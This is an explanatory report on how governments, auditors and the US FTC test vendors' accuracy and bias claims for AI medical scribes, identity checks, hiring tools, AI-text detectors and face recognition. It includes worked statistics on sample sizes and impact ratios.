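Vendors only had to describe how they limited bias. Supply Ontario did not ask for test results, although its criteria required products to handle diverse accents. A scribe that transcribes some accents less accurately than others would make more errors in the notes of patients with those accents. Two recordings could not reveal such a difference, because a tester would need many speakers with each accent.

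Supply Ontario also relied on vendors' word about security. Eleven of the 20 did not submit an outside audit report or certification, and five did not submit assessments of security threats and privacy risks. The rules let vendors give a later date for submitting these documents, and all the vendors declared that they had the necessary paperwork. Yet Supply Ontario's web page tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification".

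Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who research health technology, consider this reliance on vendors' statements more important than the errors in the notes. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they call for Supply Ontario or a third party to verify the statements independently. Vendors' marketing needs checking too. *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) reported that the website of the approved product ADGScribe carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

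### The replies from government and doctors

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It argued that the weight was appropriate because bidders also had to meet mandatory requirements before scoring. But vendors only had to attest that they met those requirements, and these attestations provided no independent evidence of accuracy. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases and to require the results of bias tests. It also agreed with the recommendation for live demonstrations, but promised only to "consider" them.

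Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, said that the errors had arisen only in testing and that doctors make the final decisions. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he told reporters that the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors", but also said that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that her own doctor had used an AI scribe during her visit. Crawford was right that the audit did not measure errors in real appointments. But the 20 products were put on the approved list after making errors in the test, and the list had been open to doctors for a year when he spoke.

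Other critics said the results were out of date, as Amazon and Cognitec had said of the tests of their products. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 invented things (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Henry Li, an emergency doctor who helped develop a scribe, made the same point in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026). AI models have improved greatly since 2024, so today's scribes probably make fewer errors. However, neither man cited a new test of the approved products. When Supply Ontario reopened the list in January 2026, it barred vendors already on it from applying (Supply Ontario, 2026), and so did not use the chance to retest their products. The age of the test also does not affect the criticism of the scoring, because a more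 accurate product would have earned few extra points.

Falk and Li also said that doctors are expected to check every note. Patients depend on how well the scribe and the doctor perform together, which Supply Ontario's test did not measure. Doctors do catch errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that his scribe had once recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining, and that he corrected it immediately. But omissions, the most common failure in the test, may be harder for a doctor to notice than incorrect statements. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that review by a clinician does not guarantee accuracy.

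Doctors use scribes so widely that even a small share of missed errors would matter. A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, supports about 1.2 million appointments a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If 1% of the notes from those appointments contained a serious error and doctors caught 95% of them, 600 errors would remain in patients' records every month. Ontario did not require its approved products to make doctors confirm that they had read a note. Spence recommended such a step, and Supply Ontario said it would look into whether it was feasible.

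The national programme's organisers did ask vendors for live demonstrations. A later evaluation found that about 90% of participating clinicians considered the scribe valuable, but their satisfaction is not evidence that the notes were accurate. England's health service requires more of vendors. Since April 2025, it has told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that vendors have registered as medical devices and that have undergone a safety assessment.

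### An advertised rate of one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, made a far more precise claim than any in the Ontario audit. Its software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit.

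The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's consumer protection law. He announced a settlement in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces paid no money, and the company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. Under the five-year agreement, Pieces must explain in its advertising what its error figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. These terms address whether the company can support its figures, and the settlement did not establish how often the software made severe errors.

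An auditor who wanted to substantiate such a rate would need a very large sample. Suppose a product makes a severe error in a share *p* of its notes, and reviewers check *n* notes at random and find no severe errors. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

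*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. At five minutes a note, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 people working full time for a year. If they found one error, they would need to check about 474,000 notes to support the same claim. If they overlooked half of all severe errors, they would need to check 600,000 notes without finding one.

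Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for the formula. If exactly one in 100,000 contained a severe error, about 54 summaries would have one. But only notes that someone has checked count in the formula. A vendor that counted only the errors its customers reported would miss any they didn't report, which is the same problem ShotSpotter's vendor had.

Disproving the claim would take much less work. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 notes would have a 1% chance of containing any severe errors. An auditor who found two could reject the claim with great confidence. A hospital could therefore run a useful check in a couple of weeks with one or two reviewers.

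### What two recordings can reveal

The same calculation shows how little a buyer learns from a clean result on a short test. The approximation 3/*n* does not work for very small samples, so these bounds come from the exact equation:

| Notes checked, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A scribe that passed on both of Ontario's test recordings could still have made errors in most of its notes. The test also could not separate good scribes from mediocre ones, because a scribe with serious errors in 1% of its notes would pass on both recordings 98% of the time, and one with serious errors in 20% would pass 64% of the time.

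Failures are more informative than passes, because a single wrong drug in a note shows that a product can make that mistake under test conditions. But failures give only a rough idea of how often the product makes mistakes. If it fails on one of two recordings, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

All 20 products processed the same two recorded conversations, so one drug name that was hard to hear could have caused all 12 drug errors. Products that used the same speech recognition software would also tend to make the same errors. The result therefore does not mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of appointments. To estimate that rate, Supply Ontario would have needed hundreds of recordings with different drugs, speakers and illnesses. But the errors were good reason to test further before approving the products.

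### An identity check tested on 214 people

Spence's auditors found a similar weakness in the Document Verification Service, which the Ontario government bought from Interac, a Canadian payments company. People will use it to prove their identity online before using government services. The software matches a live video of the person's face and checks that the video is not fake.

The government's rules require tests on data that represent the population. The vendor supplied two test reports. The first, from 2022, covered 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small". The second, from 2023, tested the detection of fakes on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, which left out people aged 31 to 50. The ministry in charge did not challenge these gaps, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for more representative tests.

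By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 214 people would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.4%. For a group that made up 5% of the sample, about 11 people, the upper bound would be 24%. The auditors found that the ministry lacked the evidence to rule out that the software treats some groups worse, but they did not find that it does. The ministry replied that it was introducing the service in phases, with tests on diverse users, and that people could verify their identity in person instead. The auditors have not yet checked this reply.

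### A system with no AI to assess

The Utah attorney general's office hired a company called Banjo in 2019 to alert police to emergencies, and accepted the company's claims without testing them. In the contract, Banjo described its system, Live Time, as "live artificial intelligence", the Deseret News reports. Banjo said it could detect events such as child abductions and shootings as they happened, using sources that included social media. Utah halted the $20.7 million contract in 2020, after news reports about the founder's past involvement with a white supremacist group. The attorney general asked the state auditor to look into privacy and bias.

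The Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) found no AI to examine for bias. Banjo told the auditor's advisory commission that it did not use techniques that met the industry definition of AI. It demonstrated a dashboard of data from government sources such as emergency call centres and traffic cameras. The company said it had an agreement to gather data from Twitter, but the reviewers saw no sign of Twitter data in the system.

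Banjo had also claimed that Live Time found the child in a mock kidnapping in eight minutes, while police took eight hours. State Auditor John Dougall told The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) that the attorney general's office never verified this. Dougall's office thought that a skilled operator could have achieved the result without AI. It added that other bidders might have been able to supply what Live Time actually did, but lost because the state judged the bids on what bidders claimed.

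The Utah Attorney General's Office (2021) replied that the review was limited and that Banjo was still building and testing the system when the state suspended the contract. The review was limited, because by then Live Time no longer held any Utah data and the company's leadership had changed. But the system's unfinished state does not explain why Utah had accepted capabilities that nobody had shown to exist. Banjo gave its demonstration to the commission in June 2020, a year after the state had awarded the contract. The auditor now advises Utah agencies to make vendors demonstrate their claims and not to accept anecdotes as proof.

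## Hiring tools audited at the expense of vendors and employers

Ontario and Utah largely accepted vendors' claims without checking them. Some vendors of hiring software have instead paid outsiders to check whether their products treat people alike regardless of sex or race. Since 2023, New York City has also required employers to publish the results of such checks. Nearly all of these audits compare how often the software selects people from each group. Employers buy the software mainly to find people who will do the job well, but the audits seldom examine whether it does this.

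### The four-fifths rule

Suppose screening software advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, which for the women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The four-fifths rule in US regulators' 1978 guidelines generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group, so the software in this example just passes.

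Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. If ten men and ten women apply and the software advances five men and three women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.6, which fails the 0.8 threshold, but chance could easily produce that result. Software that advances 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. Software that selected people at random would also pass, given enough applicants.

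### Inside pymetrics' code

The startup pymetrics sold employers a screening test of 12 computer games based on psychological studies. For each job, the employer had its best current staff, usually 50 to 100 people, play the games. A model learned to distinguish their play from other people's, and pymetrics recommended the applicants who played most like these employees.

Pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule. Before deployment, it ran each model on past players who had stated their sex and race, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each group. It then compared how many people in each group scored in the top half and in the top 30%. If an impact ratio fell below 0.8 at either cutoff, the company was supposed to retrain or abandon the model.

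A team from Northeastern University audited this procedure in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, asked whether the source code ran the test as the company's documents described and whether the models used race or sex as inputs. They also asked whether a dishonest client or a careless employee could get a biased model past the test, and whether pymetrics' data cleaning could distort the result.

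Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. Under the contract, the auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They had to keep the code, data and internal manuals confidential, and the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, agreed not to work for a competitor. Wilson has posted the contract, budget and final report, with one section redacted to protect technical details. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the academic paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

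The auditors received eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent work for clients, and one came with the full data used to build and test a model. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.

The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. Posing as a dishonest client, they fed in manipulated data about the top performers, but could not produce a biased model that passed the test. They also found that the software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

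The audit's scope was narrow, partly by agreement. The auditors had promised not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, so they did not examine combinations such as Black women, the kind of subgroup on which face analysis products had done worst. They did not check the company's later tests on real applicants, and their findings do not apply to models customised for particular clients. Nor did they examine whether the games measure anything that matters at work, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. The audit therefore supports the claim that pymetrics' standard process tested models as described, but it does not show that the models picked good employees.

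### From the test panel to real applicants

A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), used pymetrics' own records to measure what happened to real applicants. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at many employers. At 10.62% of the positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. If the software had advanced every group at the rate of the most favoured group, roughly 40,000 more applications would have moved forward, according to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

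Earlier research had averaged the results across all positions, which hid the problem. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told HRD to imagine software that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, that could look like this:

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
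| Finance job | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule for each job but gets a perfect score when the jobs are combined. Favoring Black applicants for the warehouse job does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

This is consistent with the 2020 audit, which examined only pre-deployment tests. A model can pass on a balanced panel of past players and fail on the people who apply for a particular job, because applicants may play the games differently. Clients could also choose their own cutoffs, and a model that passes when the top half or the top 30% advance may fail when only the top 10% do. Still, an employer who had read the audit as proof that the product was fair would have been wrong about many positions.

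### HireVue's audit

HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, hired ORCAA, a consulting firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to check whether its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates raised problems of fairness or bias. In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA had found the assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias, and it offered the report through its website.

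The announcement went beyond the evidence, because the audit covered only one use of one set of assessments and not the company's other products. A finding about fairness and bias also does not show whether people with high scores do better work. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), which examined early published audits of hiring systems, concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability. It called for standards on what counts as an audit and for regulators to enforce them.

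### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on the employer's website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool but may charge a fee, so these are contracted audits.

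For software that selects candidates, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For software that only gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied if it meets the other requirements. The city relied on publicity, which was meant to let job seekers avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to choose fairer ones. Other bodies handle discrimination claims. New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) tells applicants to take such claims to the city's human rights commission.

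Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because coverage depends on how they use the software. The law applies if the software's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a human conclusion. For example, it applies if software makes up 40% of a candidate's score and two interviewers contribute 30% each, but not if the software and a single interviewer each count for half. Two companies can therefore use the same product and have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell which of them should have published an audit.

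The city regulates employers because they are within its jurisdiction, while many vendors are based elsewhere. But employers and their auditors often have no direct access to the vendors' models or training data.

### Few audits to be found

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a diligent job seeker might. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

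These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which investigators can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

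Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Some interviewees thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. *Auditing Work* concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

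An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year on a larger search. The city keeps no public register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. By November 2024 the researchers had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

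In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that only nine ratios out of 386 were that low. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, an audit with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

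### How missing records can reverse a pass

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and auditors' calculations exclude those who don't. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose an audit includes 1,000 women, of whom the software advanced 450, and 1,000 men, of whom it advanced 500. The impact ratio for women is 0.90, a comfortable pass. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex, and the software advanced 100 of them. The true ratio depends on who those 400 people were:

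| The 400 applicants | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) | 500 of 1,000 (50.0%) | 0.90 |
| 200 women and 200 men, with 50 of each advanced | 500 of 1,200 (41.7%) | 550 of 1,200 (45.8%) | 0.91 |
| 320 women, 60 advanced; 80 men, 40 advanced | 510 of 1,320 (38.6%) | 540 of 1,080 (50.0%) | 0.77 |

In the last row, the pass becomes a failure. This would require women who kept their sex private to advance at a rate of 19%, compared with 45% for women who stated it. That may be unlikely, but the audit contains no information that could rule it out.

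Gerchick and colleagues calculated the widest possible range for each ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* applicants are missing from the records, then

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to this group and that the software rejected every one. In the example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32.1% to 60.7%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. Under the lower-limit assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that gave the number of missing applicants could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

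The 70% is a worst case, not an estimate of how many tools are biased. The missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once, and software seldom rejects all of them. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of these applicants the software selected, but the law requires only their total number. Auditors could also guess applicants' sex or race from their names, but this introduces errors.

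Audits often publish no result for the smallest groups, because the city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 999 people, which is enough for a useful estimate. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

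### Pooled data, invented data and the median

An audit posted by an employer may contain little of the employer's own data. The city allows auditors to pool records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. This permits the same averaging that hid the differences between positions in pymetrics' data. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results, which suggests that they drew on the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

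An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful result. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the result gave no information about the software. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate in the test data.

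The median can mislead even when the data are real. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio at that threshold is 6/14, or 0.43. An audit that follows the city's rules would report only the ratio of 1.

Vendors have nonetheless used these audits to make sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of that audit omitted both the number of applicants in each group and the number with missing information.

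### The state checks the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, a government auditor, called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

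The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. These violations were not proven, and some companies may account for more than one. But all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison left out any employer that should have published one and didn't.

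The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints better, examine audits more closely and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

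The department has since become tougher on employers in general. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment that included over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. Those cases concerned minimum pay and illegal placement fees, so they are weak evidence that the department will enforce the audit law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

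Lawsuits may put more pressure on vendors. A job seeker, Derek Mobley, is suing the software company Workday for discrimination after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. HRD reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law.

### The auditors' case

A paying client can give auditors access that outsiders would never get. Auditors needed pymetrics' help to check its code and to try to get a biased model past its tests. New York's law has gaps, but it led employers to publish results they previously had no duty to publish, and about half of the audits researchers found included an unfavourable figure. No law requires employers to measure the bias of human recruiters, so applicants know even less about that bias than about the bias of hiring tools.

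Auditors defend the practice while criticising the law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who all work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, and who disclose that interest. They want AI audits to resemble financial ones, with published criteria, trained auditors and a stated outcome. In their method, the client runs the tests and the auditor verifies the evidence. The auditor also checks whether someone at the client is responsible for bias and whether the client has assessed the risks. Lam and colleagues argue that this approach can handle organisations with hundreds of algorithms and keeps auditors from having to judge their own tests.

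They also describe how competition can lower standards. Little stops a company from choosing the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, so an auditor with strict rules may lose business. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by BABL AI that recorded a failure, even though its audits of software from the vendor Eightfold lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. A pass means that the client's analysis and procedures met BABL AI's criteria, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the impact ratios were above 0.8.

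Another audit firm, Eticas, built software to automate these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on that work to identify problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it covers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino hope other cities will write better versions of the law. Auditors profit from such laws and have reason to want more of them, but they largely agree with the academics about the weaknesses of New York's rules.

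### Testing whether the tool picks good workers

Even a perfect impact ratio would not show an employer that the software works. Bana suggests that employers regularly advance a small random sample of the applicants the software would have rejected and track how they do. Suppose 60% of the people hired on the software's recommendation get good reviews after a year. If 58% of the people hired from the random sample do too, the software is adding little and may be needlessly turning away good applicants.

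Such a test takes a long time and requires a large employer. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large benefit. A vendor could get a more precise estimate by combining results from many clients, provided it reported them separately for each kind of job. Bana says employers usually keep screening results and performance reviews in separate systems, so many would first have to link the two.

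## Accuracy claims challenged by the US Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, can make a vendor produce the evidence for its claims, whereas an employer that wants to know whether hiring software picks good workers has to collect the evidence itself. If the vendor has too little evidence, the claim is unlawful even if it is true.

### Evidence before the advertisement

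The rule long predates commercial AI. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that a company making a factual claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew it had no such basis, so a company that makes a claim without one deceives them, however good the product is.

An advertiser that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that do so. In other cases, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A false claim about a sepsis alert could lead to deaths, so its vendor would need stronger evidence than the maker of an app that recommends songs.

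A good test completed after the advertisement has run does not excuse the company, though the FTC may consider the result when deciding whether to bring a case and how strict an order to seek. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC often takes no action.

FTC staff usually ask for the evidence behind an accuracy claim in a private letter. They can follow it with a civil investigative demand, an order that works much like a subpoena. The FTC still has to show that the evidence is inadequate, but it does not have to measure the product's accuracy. The Michigan researchers needed records of 38,455 hospital stays to test Epic's sepsis model, whereas an FTC investigator could have started by asking Epic for its studies.

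### A detector trained on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month. Until June 2024, it advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, among other sources.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company had not built, trained or tested the model in its product. It used a free model that two Norwegian students, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, had made for their bachelor's thesis. They had trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The students had also released a version trained partly on introductions to Wikipedia articles, but Workado used the one trained only on abstracts.

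Sivesind and Winje tested their models on texts that they had kept out of the training data. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they reported 98.2% accuracy on research abstracts, almost exactly Workado's figure. Their results for non-academic text, which the FTC quotes, were much worse:

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
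|---|---|---|
| All texts classified correctly | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| AI-written texts caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human-written texts cleared | 96.7% | 95.8% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes people wrote half the texts in each test and each column describes a single test. For non-academic text, the result is 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8. If these assumptions hold, then in non-academic text the model recognized human writing about as reliably as it did in academic text, but missed nearly half of the AI writing.

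The FTC's April 2025 announcement of the case described the 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text, and quoted an official saying the product "did no better than a coin toss". *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026) also repeats the figure as an accuracy rate. But the model would wrongly flag only about 4% of human writers, far fewer than the half expected from a coin toss. The coin-toss comparison fits only a narrower use that the complaint also describes, in which marketers check whether anyone will notice that AI wrote their copy. The mistake does not weaken the case, because an accuracy of 74.5% is still far below the claimed 98.3%.

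The FTC called these results "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. The complaint mentions no test by the FTC itself. The agency only needed to compare the advertisement with Workado's evidence, which came from a different kind of text and from one AI system instead of four. Workado could have supported a claim of 98% accuracy on research abstracts written by ChatGPT, but a tool advertised that way would have attracted few paying marketers.

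### Human writers flagged as machines

A false alarm from an AI-text detector can lead a teacher to accuse an honest student of cheating, and the risk may be higher for non-native English speakers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made few errors on the American ones.

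Many detectors of that time flagged predictable wording, and second-language writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so first language may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap this large was a good reason not to punish a student based only on a detector's result.

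Detectors have improved since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free one based on RoBERTa, the language model that Sivesind and Winje had also started from. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram's, made very few errors of either kind. The comparison covered different genres, lengths and AI models, so it does not show whether the gap for non-native writers has closed. Some tests in 2026 used only AI text that other software had rewritten to evade detection. These tests measure how much AI text a detector misses, but they can't show whether it wrongly flags human writing because they include none.

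Vendors now claim accuracy as high as Workado did. In *What Is Originality.ai's Academic Model for Students and Teachers?*, Originality.ai, whose earlier detector was among the seven tested in 2023, claims 99.6% accuracy on text from GPT-5 and a false positive rate below 1%. If non-native speakers made up only 5% of the writers tested, their false positive rate could be 10% and the overall rate could still be below 1%. A school with many international students should therefore ask for the rate among non-native speakers.

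### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

The FTC's action against IntelliVision concerned claims about gender and racial subgroups. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company advertised its face recognition software as having no gender or racial bias, which it attributed to training on "millions of faces". IntelliVision's parent company built the software into home security products that people unlock with their faces.

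The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision alleges that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company used software to make many variants of each image. Such variants can differ in angle or lighting, but they add no new people.

IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST's face recognition tests in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, though the complaint does not give the size of the differences. In December 2023, none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 best at recognising two pictures of the same person. According to the FTC, IntelliVision also had no tests of its own to support its claim that its software was among the most accurate on the market.

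The FTC alleged that the claims about training data and market-leading accuracy were false or misleading. It alleged that two other claims, that the software had zero bias and that a photo or video could not fool it, were "false or unsubstantiated". This second charge did not require the FTC to prove that the software was biased.

The FTC did not have to define bias to challenge IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias". Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that equal error rates are only one possible meaning of bias, and that the developers' intentions or diligence might also matter. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, he thought it had to support every reasonable one, including equal error rates. Hardly any vendor could support a "zero bias" claim in every reasonable sense, because measures of equal treatment can conflict.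 Pymetrics' claim that its models met the four-fifths rule was much easier to support because it named the measure.

### What the settlements require

Both companies settled. IntelliVision's order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025), and Workado's became final in August 2025. Both orders generally last 20 years.

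Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado must have reliable evidence each time it makes a claim about how well its detectors work. The evidence must be timely, so an old test might be enough until newer AI models make it outdated. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets the order more strictly, as requiring a new test for every new claim. Workado must also keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, a record of how it kept training texts out of the test, and any evidence that contradicts its claims.

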